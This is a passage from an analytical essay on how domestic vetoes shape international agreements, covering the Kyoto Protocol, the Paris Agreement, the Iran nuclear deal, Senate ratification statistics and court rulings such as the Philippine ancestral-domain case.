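If the American accusation is true, the unratified ban did not stop China from testing, and the opponents of 1999 were right about cheating. Yet DiNanno also said that China hid its tests because it knew they violated its commitments, and hiding a test limits what can be learned from it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a National Academy of Sciences report which found that decoupling in rock reduces the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-ton test would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The same report said that tests of 100 to 1,000 tons could help a country improve its weapon designs, so supporters in 1999 were too quick to dismiss tests of that size. Even so, on this account the ban pushed China towards smaller tests, from which it learned less.

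The monitoring network is the part of the treaty that works best without ratification. It has 307 of its planned 337 facilities running and has detected all six North Korean tests. The United States was paying about a quarter of the treaty organization's budget when the Senate rejected the treaty, and attempts in Congress to cut the money in 1998 and 1999 failed. It is evidently easier to get a majority in Congress to pay for monitoring data than to get two-thirds of the Senate to accept a permanent ban.

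Restraint of this kind is easy to abandon. If the treaty had come into force with the United States as a party, Trump would have had to invoke its withdrawal clause before testing. Instead, he announced the order in a social media post. The reasons for the delay since then are less clear, but the Arms Control Association points to opposition in Congress and among the public, and to the likelihood that other countries would respond with their own tests.

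## The Kyoto Protocol and the climate agreements that avoided the Senate

The Senate never voted on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement in which industrialized countries promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but didn't submit it to the Senate because they expected to lose the vote. This anticipated veto kept the United States out of Kyoto as effectively as the Senate's 1920 vote had kept it out of the League of Nations, and later presidents planned their climate diplomacy around the likelihood of a Senate veto.

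### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

Kyoto grew out of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a general treaty that the Senate approved by voice vote. Susan Biniaz, the State Department's lead climate lawyer for decades, described the bargain behind that vote in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026). Republicans wanted an assurance that the treaty's emissions aim for industrialized countries would not be legally binding. They also obtained a looser assurance that any later agreement with binding targets would come back to the Senate.

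In Berlin in 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate new limits for industrialized countries only. Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010) report in *Why the United States did not become a party* that the Clinton administration accepted this against the advice of several lawmakers, and that many senators felt ignored.

The Senate responded on 25 July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, with a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), the United States should not sign a climate agreement that did either of two things:

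- bound industrialized countries to new limits without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period;
- caused "serious harm to the economy of the United States".

The Byrd-Hagel resolution passed 95 to 0 (Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*). It expressed only the "sense of the Senate", so the president was legally free to ignore it. But Hagel told colleagues that it put the administration "on notice", and that negotiating a treaty with "no hope of ratification" did not help American credibility (Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997)).

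The senators voted unanimously but for different reasons. Hagel doubted that global warming was a problem, while Byrd thought the danger was real and wanted China and India to share the work. Senators who wanted a broader treaty and senators who wanted no treaty could both support the resolution. The vote was therefore good evidence that the Senate would reject a treaty without developing countries, but it gave little reason to expect that including them would secure approval.

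### Why American negotiators accepted the text

Six senators, including Hagel, went to Kyoto with the American delegation. Byrd reported to the Senate the next month that developing countries had "steadfastly and adamantly" refused binding commitments (Congressional Record (1998)). The final text set no targets for them, while the United States promised to cut its own emissions to 7 percent below the 1990 level in the period 2008 to 2012. The protocol therefore breached the Senate's first condition. Nobody could say whether it breached the second, because the administration had not produced a full economic analysis.

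Putnam's theory implies that negotiators won't spend time on a deal that cannot pass at home. Hovi and colleagues interviewed 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers to find out why the Kyoto negotiators did.

Pressure during the negotiations partly explains why the Americans accepted the treaty. The European Union wanted a cut of 15 percent, and its ministers needed an ambitious result to show voters. The Americans insisted on no cut below 1990 levels until Vice President Al Gore arrived and told them to be more flexible. One German interviewee recalled that the Europeans then inferred they could get a deal on their own terms. But the conference worked by consensus, so the Americans could have refused any text that left out developing countries. Pressure therefore explains why they agreed to a 7 percent cut better than it explains why they accepted a treaty that the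 Senate had already ruled out.

A more cynical explanation is that the administration had given up on the Senate and wanted to look good on climate. This explanation received the most support from the interviewees and also the harshest criticism. One German summarized the American reasoning as "We can always blame the bad guys", meaning the Republicans. But Hovi and colleagues point out that an administration that wanted to blame Republicans would have sent them the treaty and made them reject it.

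Signing also had practical value, according to a statement from the time reproduced in the Lawrence Hall of Science's *CC9.2. U.S. and Kyoto*. It would keep the United States in the negotiations over emissions trading rules and give Americans the credibility to persuade developing countries to join, without yet putting binding obligations on American companies.

Several American interviewees described a plan to get the missing commitments later, through side agreements with the largest developing countries. One said the White House would not submit the treaty without those commitments because "we knew it was going to be shredded". The administration promoted voluntary targets in talks with China and others. In November 1998 Argentina's president announced that his country would accept a target. The United States signed Kyoto within 24 hours, but the larger developing countries did not accept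 targets.

The hope of later commitments fits the administration's behaviour best, since three years after Kyoto it was still seeking a version that could pass. That behaviour is also compatible with wanting the credit. The interviews can't settle how sincere the hope was, because they took place about a decade after the events, some of the Americans were defending their own record, and nobody from a developing country took part. They do make it unlikely that the Americans had misread the Senate, though some Europeans had. One European thought his colleagues overestimated the president's power to override senators, and another remembered the reaction that "Parliaments pass resolutions all the time". Kyoto is therefore a poor example of involuntary defection as Putnam described it, because the American negotiators knew that the deal, as it stood, would fail at home.

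### Did the resolution win better terms?

If the Schelling conjecture is right, the 95 to 0 vote should have helped the American negotiators a great deal. In 2003 Byrd described the resolution as an effort to strengthen the administration's bargaining position by letting negotiators point to a Congress "looking over their shoulders".

The Americans did win many concessions. Byrd's speech lists emissions trading, which lets countries buy and sell the right to emit, and credits for paying for cleaner technology in developing countries. The treaty covered all six gases the Americans wanted, and its first targets applied from 2008, later than the Europeans wanted. The Pentagon got an exemption for fuel used in military operations under a UN mandate. Iraq had objected and could have blocked the exemption, but the chairman gaveled it through after the Iraqi delegation had left the room. The administration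 calculated that generous counting rules reduced the real American cut from 7 percent to about 3 percent.

It is harder to show that the resolution produced these gains. A German interviewee said that Byrd-Hagel "was clearly a bargaining chip and it was used". But other governments badly wanted the world's largest emitter in the treaty, which would have given the Americans leverage even without the resolution. The Americans also handled the threat poorly. According to one American, relations between the White House and Congress were too bad for a coordinated strategy. Another German could not tell whether hints of trouble in the Senate were "real or just part of a poker game", and Gore's call for flexibility must have made them look less real.

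The resolution also required a concession that the Europeans could not make. They could give way on trading rules and dates, and those concessions bore on the second condition because trading would make the cuts cheaper. Byrd estimated that the United States would have to emit over 30 percent less than it otherwise would by 2008–2012, and he thought such a reduction implausible without trading. But only China, India and other developing countries could satisfy the first condition. The Berlin agreement had promised them an exemption, and they lost nothing obvious by insisting on it. The Americans thus got better terms from the governments that most wanted them to join, but the treaty was still outside the American win-set.

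Byrd asked Clinton to delay signing, using reasoning similar to Schelling's. If Clinton signed, developing countries might conclude that the president "has talked tough, but he is signing his name", and hold out more stubbornly.

### Rejection without a vote

Clinton left office without submitting the protocol to the Senate. In March 2001 his successor, George W. Bush, rejected it for the two reasons the Senate had given, that it exempted "80 percent of the world" and would seriously harm the economy. He cited the 95 to 0 vote as proof of a consensus against it. Some foreign leaders said they were shocked, although Bush had opposed Kyoto during his campaign.

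The American refusal did not stop the protocol, though it would have under the test ban treaty's rule. Kyoto needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialized ones to account for 55 percent of that group's carbon emissions. A German interviewee said the negotiators had set these thresholds partly so that the protocol could take effect without the United States. The European Union still had to make a great effort to bring in Russia, and the protocol entered into force only in February 2005.

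Kyoto then operated without the United States, the largest emitter of the 1990s, and without limits on the countries whose emissions were growing fastest. In *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Lieberman (2009) noted that China's emissions had already overtaken those of the United States. He argued that the resolution was "still U.S. policy" because it covered talks in Kyoto "or thereafter".

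Presidents who withhold a treaty because they expect the Senate to reject it avoid a defeat, but the limits of the win-set stay unknown. A protocol with emissions targets for China might have won 67 votes, or it might still have lost to senators who, like Hagel, doubted the need for any treaty.

### How the Paris Agreement avoided the Senate

Bush's own officials returned to the climate talks late in his second term, seeking an agreement in which each country, including China, chose its own non-binding actions and reported on them. Biniaz (2019) recalls in *The Paris Agreement* that they ran out of time and probably lacked the credibility to get it. President Obama's team wanted much the same thing. They did not want to lead other countries towards another Kyoto and then announce that the United States couldn't join.

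American negotiators first tried to avoid the Senate in Copenhagen in 2009, with an accord that was not legally binding. Congress still limited what they could offer. The House had passed a climate bill that would cut emissions by 17 percent, but the Senate had not. Biniaz helped write the American pledge as "in the range of 17%", in line with "anticipated" legislation, but the Senate never passed the bill.

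The Paris Agreement of 2015 combined features of Kyoto and Copenhagen, using an idea from New Zealand. Each country sets its own target without negotiating it with the others. The agreement legally requires each country to submit its target, explain it, update it, report its emissions and accept a review, but does not require it to meet the target.

This division let the United States join without a new Senate vote. Because the targets were not binding, the agreement avoided the kind of commitment that senators in 1992 had wanted brought back to the Senate. Biniaz argues that for the remaining, mostly procedural duties, Obama could rely on his own constitutional powers, the 1992 convention that the Senate had already approved, and existing legislation. Before the Paris conference, the administration told the Foreign Relations Committee that it would treat the result as an executive agreement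 if the targets were non-binding. The United States joined in 2016.

Biniaz says the legality is "not a close case", though she was defending an agreement she had helped to negotiate. Opponents continued to invoke the resolution. One senator told colleagues in 2015 that Paris had done little about the unequal treatment of rich and poor countries, and recalled the 95 to 0 vote (Congressional Record). Hagel disagreed, testifying in 2019 that he had supported Paris because it met the resolution's requirements. His view deserves some weight because he co-wrote those requirements, but by then he had also served as Obama's defense secretary.

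The drawback of avoiding the Senate is that nothing in the agreement forces a country to cut its emissions. George W. Bush once called it useless for this reason, according to the Harvard law professor Jody Freeman, who interviewed Biniaz. Biniaz answers that a treaty with binding, negotiated targets would have lost both the United States and China. She adds that the world was heading for nearly four degrees of warming before Paris and is in a much better position now, though cheaper clean energy is probably part of the reason.

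Paris is better evidence for the Schelling conjecture than Kyoto. After the United States had stayed out of Kyoto for more than a decade, nobody could think the Senate was bluffing, and other governments accepted a design close to the one American negotiators had asked for. But most developing countries also refused to negotiate their targets, so on this point the Americans were asking for something many others wanted too.

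### The Iran nuclear deal

Obama used his own authority for a second major agreement in 2015, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States and five other powers. In return, Iran would regain access to energy markets and the global financial system once inspectors verified that it had taken the agreed steps.

Congress secured a say in the Iran nuclear deal by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act while the talks were still going on. Obama signed the act on 22 May 2015. It gave Congress a set period to review the deal and vote to approve or disapprove it (Center for American Progress, *Executive Power and the Role of Congress*, 2016).

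Under the act, the president could veto a resolution of disapproval, and Congress could override the veto only by a two-thirds vote in each house. So 34 senators, the number needed to defeat a treaty, could save the Iran deal by upholding the veto. A majority of the Senate opposed the deal, but its supporters prevented a final vote on the resolution, and the deal went ahead.

In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal and began to restore the sanctions. This harmed Iran because it had to restrict its nuclear programme before it received any sanctions relief. Countries that had cut their emissions under the Paris Agreement were less exposed to a US withdrawal, because many of those cuts were worth making for other reasons.

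### Easier to join and easier to leave

| Agreement | How the United States approved it | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Two-thirds of the Senate | 1992 | Takes effect 27 February 2027 |
| Paris Agreement | President alone | 2016 | 4 November 2020 |
| Paris Agreement, second time | President alone | 19 February 2021 | 27 January 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | President, after review by Congress | 2015 | May 2018 |

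When a president joins an agreement without Congress, the next president can easily leave it the same way. Both of the 2015 agreements survived Congress, but the United States left them after a single change of president. The Paris negotiators had worked hard to meet the Senate's objections, yet Biniaz notes in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel* that the resolution seems to have played no part in the Trump administration's assessment of Paris. Trump could have stayed in and replaced Obama's target with a weaker one.

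A Senate vote would have given only limited legal protection against a later withdrawal. According to Biniaz, most lawyers think a president may withdraw from a treaty the Senate has approved, if the treaty's terms allow it and neither the Senate nor a statute has set limits. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in *Goldwater v. Carter*. Trump has now given notice of withdrawal from the 1992 convention itself, which the Senate had approved. The United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7* (2026) dates the notice to 27 February 2026. No other country has ever announced that it would leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

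A two-thirds Senate vote gives an agreement mainly political protection. An agreement that wins 67 votes usually has supporters in both parties, and a later president would offend more people by leaving it. The United States stayed in the convention longer than in the Paris Agreement. In Trump's first term, some officials wanted to leave both and others wanted to stay in Paris with a new target, so they compromised by leaving Paris and staying in the convention. This is only modest evidence for the value of a Senate vote, because the convention also requires much less of its members.

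An agreement's text can slow a country's exit, however the country approved it. A party to the Paris Agreement must wait three years before giving notice and another year before its withdrawal takes effect. Trump announced his first withdrawal in June 2017 but could not complete it until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election, which he lost. By his second term, the three years had passed. He gave notice on 27 January 2025, a week after taking office, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d* (2025).

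An agreement that is easy to approve is also easy to rejoin. President Biden signed the papers to rejoin the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, and the United States was a member again thirty days later. Biniaz suspects that some in the second Trump administration wanted to leave the UN climate convention partly to stop a later president from doing the same, since only members of the convention can belong to Paris.

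A future president could try to rejoin the convention through a new two-thirds vote in the Senate, an ordinary law passed by both houses, or the Senate's original consent of 1992. Biniaz favours the third route, on the theory that the consent never expired. She cites the International Labor Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. In each case one president joined, another left and a third rejoined under the original authority. But that authority came from statutes, and nobody has tested whether a Senate resolution lasts in the same way. Senator John Barrasso and 23 other Republicans want to close this route with a bill that would require a two-thirds Senate vote to join or rejoin any climate agreement and restrict spending on agreements that haven't had such a vote. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass.

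In November 2026 the United States sent no official delegation to the annual UN climate conference in Turkey. Democratic lawmakers and governors, whose party had just made gains in the congressional elections, went anyway and promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). Congressional victories don't give them the power to rejoin the agreement, and a president who rejoined could not promise that the next one would stay. Biniaz warned in 2019 that other governments, having largely accepted the American design for the agreement, might hesitate to accommodate the United States again.

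## What the statistics of treaty ratification show

The League, the test ban and Kyoto are famous because they failed, so they are a poor guide to how often treaties fail. According to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*, the US Senate had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21 by 1999, a rejection rate of about 1.4 percent. Patrick counted only four outright rejections since the Second World War in *More Treaty Gridlock* (2014).

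### Treaties that failed without a vote

Most treaties that fail in the Senate never come to a vote. *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements* (Woolf, 2015) cites an analyst's count of 22 treaties that the Senate rejected and 108 that it blocked by refusing to vote. The Senate has approved 1,523 treaties, so about 8 percent appear to have failed there, although the counts stop in different years.

Counts of Senate action also miss treaties that a president signs but never sends to the Senate, as Clinton did with Kyoto. No official list of these exists. Kelley and Pevehouse, in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, built one for multilateral treaties by searching treaty databases and checking the result with the State Department. They found 352 that the United States had signed and that were awaiting action at some point after 1967. Presidents had sent 320 of these to the Senate,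 and the United States had ratified about three-quarters of the 352.

The failure rate is therefore about 1, 8 or 25 percent, depending on what one counts. The 25 percent figure counts as failures some treaties that may still pass, and it excludes two-party treaties, which are mostly routine. Kelley and Pevehouse report that 88 percent of the two-party treaties sent to the Senate between 1967 and 2011 fell into five standard categories, such as tax and extradition, and that the Senate often approves several of them in one vote.

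Approval has also become slower. Between 1949 and 2000 the Senate approved 510 of 850 treaties within a year, but from 2009 to 2012 it approved only one that quickly, according to Patrick. It can still act quickly when it wants to. In 2022 it approved NATO membership for Finland and Sweden by 95 votes to 1, 23 days after receiving the documents, according to the Senate's list of *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*.

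### Fewer treaties and more executive agreements

Presidents now send the Senate far fewer treaties than they used to. The average was about 32 per two-year Congress from 1949 to 2008, and eight in President Obama's first term. Just Security counted 38 treaties from Obama's eight years. The Senate approved 15 of them while he was in office and at least six later. The Foreign Relations Committee's list of treaties includes two documents from the Congress of 2023 to 2025 and one from the current Congress. That one is a legal-assistance treaty with the United Arab Emirates dated 14 January 2025, the week before President Trump returned to office. The list has gaps, so Trump may have sent treaties that it omits.

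The United States now makes most of its international agreements as executive agreements or as written commitments that are not legally binding. The State Department reported 311 of these to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, according to *International Commitments* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO. The committee's list shows three treaty documents from the same eighteen months. The true number of agreements is higher because the figure excludes classified ones and any that agencies failed to pass on. According to Lawfare, agreements regularly go unreported.

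Some important recent deals took this route. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) describes an investment fund with Ukraine that rests only on the president's constitutional powers, and a memorandum with Iran, signed on 17 June 2026, that is not legally binding. Congress can still object to such deals or refuse to fund them, but only if it knows about them. GAO found that 90 of the 311 reached Congress late. Congress still did not know about one agreement nearly five months after it was concluded in early November 2024. In the late 1980s and again from 2005 to 2007, Congress denied money for carrying out agreements that the department had reported late.

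The decline in U.S. treaty-making had causes besides the Senate. Buys (2014), in *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice*, found that the United States joined a record 105 multilateral treaties in the 1990s and only 62 in the next decade. Buys attributes part of the fall to the attacks of September 2001, which ended a period of unusual cooperation that had followed the Cold War. Patrick puts more weight on partisanship, but adds that Obama's White House made little political effort on treaties.

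The Senate has also grown more demanding about the treaties it approves. In the 1960s and 1970s, the United States attached reservations or similar conditions to 11 or 12 percent of the multilateral treaties it joined. By the 2000s, the share was 34 percent. Conditions ought to make approval easier, because senators can opt out of the parts they dislike, yet the number of treaties fell.

### Why treaties with enough votes stall

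Some treaties inside the win-set never get a vote. The Law of the Sea Convention, for example, has at times had the support of more than two-thirds of senators, according to an account that Kelley and Pevehouse cite.

Their explanation is that a treaty takes time which politicians would rather spend on something else. The Senate has few free days for debate. Even opponents too few to defeat a treaty can threaten to use up several of those days, and a leader who expects this may decide to spend the time on a health bill instead. Senator Richard Lugar complained in 2009 that leaders of both parties avoided forcing votes on treaties for this reason. Supporting a treaty also rarely helps a politician win an election. A State Department treaty official told Kelley, "Treaties don't have a constituency".

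Under this theory, a president whose party is strong in Congress should find treaties easier to pass, but also has more reason to spend legislative time on domestic laws, since more of them can pass. Kelley and Pevehouse found that the second effect is larger. When the president's party had a share of seats one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation), treaties waited about 25 percent longer before going to the Senate. Obama may be an example. As a senator, he signed a letter urging President George W. Bush to submit a treaty on tobacco control, but six years into his own presidency he had not submitted it either.

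The Senate's calendar fits the theory as well. Senators approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, when little domestic legislation moves, and 4.2 in years without a national election. With other factors held constant, treaties moved about 40 percent more slowly outside presidential election years. Those that needed new domestic laws took about 40 percent longer. (Kelley and Pevehouse convert each of these effects into a delay of six years, but they do so for a human rights treaty, the slowest kind, so the percentages are a better guide.)

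The Senate approved treaties no faster in a president's final year than in years when the president was seeking re-election, which counts against the rival explanation that departing presidents push treaties through to improve their legacies. Opinions about treaties also matter. A committee chair who was one standard deviation more conservative lengthened the Senate's deliberations by almost 40 percent, about as much as the election calendar did.

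### Delays in 2,595 investment treaties

The American Senate is unusual, so its record may be a poor guide to vetoes elsewhere. Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, studied bilateral investment treaties, which protect companies that invest abroad. Almost every country has signed at least one. Their terms vary little, so differences in how long they take to ratify are more likely to come from the countries than from the texts.

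The sample covers 2,595 treaties among 176 states, signed between 1959 and 2007. Nearly 80 percent had taken effect by 2007, and about half of all such treaties did so within two years of signature. Others went decades without taking effect. One that France and Chad signed in 1960 was still not in force in 2007. Brazil ratified none of the fourteen it signed in the 1990s.

Haftel and Thompson scored each country from zero (the legislature has no vote on treaties) to three (one or both chambers must approve them by more than a simple majority). For each pair of countries they used the higher score, assuming that the slower country determines when a treaty takes effect. They then estimated how the score affected the chance that a treaty not yet in force would take effect in a given month.

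Formal hurdles made a large difference. An increase of one standard deviation in the score reduced that monthly chance by more than 25 percent. The model predicts that almost all treaties take effect within five years when neither country's legislature has a vote, but only about half do when one country needs majorities in two chambers. General checks on the executive, such as courts, regional governments and rival parties, had a smaller effect, about 8 percent for a similar increase.

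Treaties took effect sooner when ratification was more predictable. The wait was shorter when both partners had a good record of ratifying earlier treaties, and slightly shorter when both were democratic. This agrees with Iida's model, in which ratification fails because of uncertainty. American officials told Haftel and Thompson that they expect every investment treaty they negotiate to be ratified. One complained that the Russian parliament's objections to a treaty signed in 1992 had been "impossible to anticipate".

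The data show when each treaty took effect but not when each country ratified it, so the higher ratification hurdle in a pair of countries may not always have caused the delay. A study of dozens of near-identical treaties per country is still much better evidence than a few famous cases. Its central finding, that ratification takes longer when the legislature must vote, is unsurprising.

### How many agreements, and how strong

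If veto players block agreements as well as delaying them, countries with more veto players should make fewer agreements. *Domestic institutions and the ratification of international agreements* tested this on 99 democracies between 1975 and 2010 and found no link between the number of veto players and the number of agreements a country made. Countries did make fewer agreements if they had majoritarian elections, and more if their democracy was long established or their courts lacked independence.

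Tsebelis's own theory implies that the number of veto players is a crude measure, because a new one who agrees with the others changes nothing. The number of agreements might also stay the same even with more veto players, because negotiators can offer a sceptical legislature a weaker agreement instead of none.

Domestic veto players seem to limit what governments commit to in trade agreements. Since the Second World War, trade agreements have contained fewer commitments to open markets when the governments involved faced more powerful veto players at home. These agreements also have weaker procedures for settling disputes and leave more room to restore protection through measures such as anti-dumping duties. The pattern appears across more than a dozen features of the agreements. A change from few veto-player constraints to many typically has 1.5 to 2 times the effect of a comparable change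 in how democratic the countries are.

This is close to what Milner and Rosendorff's model predicted. A veto player who wants trade protection counts a weaker agreement as a success, but exporters and consumers lose from it, and their loss would not appear in any record of treaty votes.

### Why few rejections can mean a strong veto

The treaties that reach a vote are not a random sample of possible deals, because negotiators have already dropped or rewritten those they expected the legislature to reject. Researchers call this problem selection. Suppose one legislature would approve all 100 deals a government could make, and another would refuse 40 of them as first drafted. If negotiators foresee every refusal and drop or rewrite those 40 deals to avoid it, both legislatures will approve every treaty they vote on, and their approval rates won't show that the second one constrained the negotiators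 more.

| Legislature | What negotiators do | Deals signed | Deals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | Sign all 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Would refuse 40 | Drop those 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Would refuse 40 | Rewrite those 40 until they can pass | 100 | 0 |
| Would refuse 40 | Drop 35 and misjudge 5 | 65 | 5 |

In the first three rows the legislature rejects nothing, yet in two of them it has a powerful veto. The first and third rows even show the same number of agreements, though in the third the legislature has changed the terms of 40. Rejections appear only where negotiators guess wrong, so the rejection rate measures their foresight more than the legislature's power. (It also reflects motives. Haftel and Thompson note that Brazil's government signed its investment treaties partly to shift the debate at home, which it could do without ratifying them.)

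The Senate's 1.4 percent rejection rate is not evidence that its veto is weak, because the rate leaves out agreements that never reached a vote there. For example, negotiators designed the Paris Agreement from the start to avoid needing the Senate's approval.

A study that begins with signed treaties will miss most of this influence. Kelley and Pevehouse look beyond Senate votes by including treaties that presidents signed but held back from the Senate, but their data leave out deals that nobody signed. Haftel and Thompson face the same limit. As a check, they estimated a model that accounts for which countries sign investment treaties, and the results were largely the same. The study of 99 democracies can detect deals that governments dropped, since these lower its count, but not deals they weakened.

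Researchers who study trade agreements handle selection best, because they examine the terms and compare countries that made agreements with countries that did not. They separate the two stages by assuming that alliances and distance affect whether two countries make an agreement but not what it contains. Governments tend to reuse a standard template, which supports this assumption, but close allies might trust each other with deeper commitments, which would undermine it. No data set includes the talks that officials decided never to begin.

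### When the Senate asks for changes

Rewriting a treaty is much harder once it is signed. During the 2015 debate over the Iran nuclear deal, some opponents argued that Congress could reject it and get a better one. Woolf checked this claim against about 20 arms control agreements over sixty years. The Senate had rejected one, the test ban treaty, and had held back from voting on three others that it would probably have rejected. American negotiators reopened talks on only one of the four.

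The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet explosions from a distance, so they asked for on-site monitoring and got it. Most analysts think the change improved the treaty, but it delayed the treaty's entry into force by nearly fifteen years. Both countries promised to respect the limit in the meantime.

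The Chemical Weapons Convention took less time. Its supporters postponed a vote in 1996 because they were unsure of winning, but the Senate approved the treaty by 74 to 26 the following April. The Senate added nearly 30 conditions on how the United States would carry out the treaty, none of which required other governments to agree to a new text.

### The price of approval

Presidents can also leave a treaty's terms unchanged and win votes through concessions at home. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz studied these concessions in arms control in *The Ratification Premium*. They list fifteen major agreements since 1945, either with the Soviet Union or Russia or among a wider group of countries. The Senate approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. The numbers are too small to show that Democrats fail more often. Kreps and colleagues argue that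 Democrats usually succeed but make larger concessions.

In their model, most senators cannot judge whether an arms treaty is safe. If a hawkish president proposes cuts, senators can infer that the other side is likely to comply, because a hawk would not want the cuts otherwise. A dovish president might want to cut weapons even if the other side cheated, so senators can infer much less from the proposal. They look instead to a colleague who knows the subject. Such specialists tend to be more hawkish than the rest of the Senate, and may refuse to endorse the treaty unless they get something in return, usually more spending on weapons it does not cover. This extra concession is the "ratification premium".

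In the model, an endorsement is informative even when the specialist gets something in return, because the specialist knows whether the treaty is safe and would demand more to endorse a dangerous one. Other senators can see how much the specialist got and judge the treaty accordingly. In practice, they would also need to know how much of the demand was partisan, since a senator who simply wants to deny the president a victory will ask for more too. Kreps and colleagues concede that partisan motives are hard to tell apart from concerns about safety.

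They compare two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Agreement | President | Main payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | New submarines and bombers | Approved 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Faster growth in defence spending | Withdrawn |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush | Almost none | Approved with no votes against |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons | Approved 71–26 |

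Nixon's concessions were easy for him to make. His adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined to do" these things anyway. But Carter had to give up something he cared about. Senator Sam Nunn, a respected Democrat on military matters, wanted defence spending to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and Carter had asked for 3 percent. In December 1979 Carter offered about 4 percent. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he withdrew the treaty.

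It is uncertain whether SALT II would otherwise have passed. Kreps and colleagues think Carter came close, and cite a historian who concluded that a vote in August 1979 would have succeeded. Woolf judges that support was probably too weak even before the invasion. Nunn was not fully satisfied with the 4 percent offer and signed another critical letter five days later.

New START is the clearest case of a premium that worked. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, not far below the 1,700 to 2,200 allowed by Bush's treaty, and Obama's officials expected an easy vote. Republicans looked for guidance to Jon Kyl, who had organized the opposition to the test ban in 1999. The administration contacted him at least thirty times. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernize nuclear weapons and the facilities that maintain them. After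 Republicans gained seats in November, he added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion.

Kyl then came out against the treaty. Obama kept the money on offer, won over another Republican, Bob Corker, and collected endorsements from former Republican secretaries of state. The treaty passed with six votes to spare.

The premium was smaller than $85 billion, because Obama agreed that some modernization was necessary. He said the package went beyond what he would have chosen, but nobody knows by how much. Only the last $4.1 billion looks like a direct response to the bargaining. The comparison with Bush is also imperfect, because any president might have paid more in 2010. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, New START had a new inspection system for senators to examine, and the parties were further apart than in 2002. The model itself implies that presidents have to concede more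 when polarization is higher, and that they will turn to executive agreements if they find the concessions too large.

Side payments of this kind can undo part of what the other side bargained for. Russia agreed to limits on warheads, and the American government won approval for them by promising to improve the weapons that remained. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected or demanded compensation in 1979 or 2010. A partner that cared more about overall military strength than about the items listed in the treaty might have abandoned the deal.

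## Court rulings that stopped or weakened agreements

An agreement can fail in court even if the legislature approved it or didn't need to. Judges usually decide whether the officials who made the agreement had the power to do so, or whether anyone in the country is legally required to carry it out. They seldom decide whether it is wise.

| Legal problem | Example | When the court became involved |
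|---|---|---|
| Negotiators promised something only others could grant | Philippine peace agreement, 2008 | Just before signing |
| A duty owed abroad had no force in domestic courts | *Medellín v. Texas*, 2008 | Decades after ratification |
| The president lacked legal authority for the tariffs behind a set of bargains | US emergency tariffs, 2026 | After the bargains were struck |
| Legislators doubted that an agreement was lawful | EU–Mercosur trade agreement, 2026 | Before ratification |

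### A promise to amend the Philippine constitution

The Philippine government began peace talks in 1996 with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a Muslim rebel group on the southern island of Mindanao. By 2008 the negotiators had drafted a memorandum on "ancestral domain", the land the Moros regard as historically theirs. The memorandum would have set up a self-governing entity with its own police and courts, the right to open trade missions abroad, and a 75 percent share of the output from its natural resources. The existing Muslim autonomous region would have formed the core of the entity. Some neighbouring areas were to vote within a year on whether to join, and others after 25 years.

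The two sides planned to sign in Kuala Lumpur on 5 August 2008. On 23 July the province of North Cotabato, parts of which might have joined the new entity, asked the Supreme Court to make the government disclose the text and consult the public first. The city of Zamboanga filed a similar case. On 4 August the court ordered the government not to sign. The government then abandoned the memorandum, dissolved its negotiating panel and argued that the judges had nothing left to decide. They ruled anyway, by eight votes to seven, that the memorandum was unconstitutional.

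Justice Conchita Carpio Morales, writing for the majority in *Province of North Cotabato v. Government of the Republic of the Philippines* (2008), found that officials had not consulted the affected communities as the law required, and that the planned relationship between the entity and the central government implied a state on its way to independence.

The negotiators knew that many of the memorandum's terms conflicted with existing law, so they had added a clause saying that those terms would take effect only after the "necessary changes to the legal framework". The government's lawyers said this made the memorandum only a list of points for further negotiation. But the court read the clause to mean that the changes would definitely happen and only their timing was undecided. President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo could not guarantee the changes, because only Congress, a constitutional convention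 or the voters could change the constitution.

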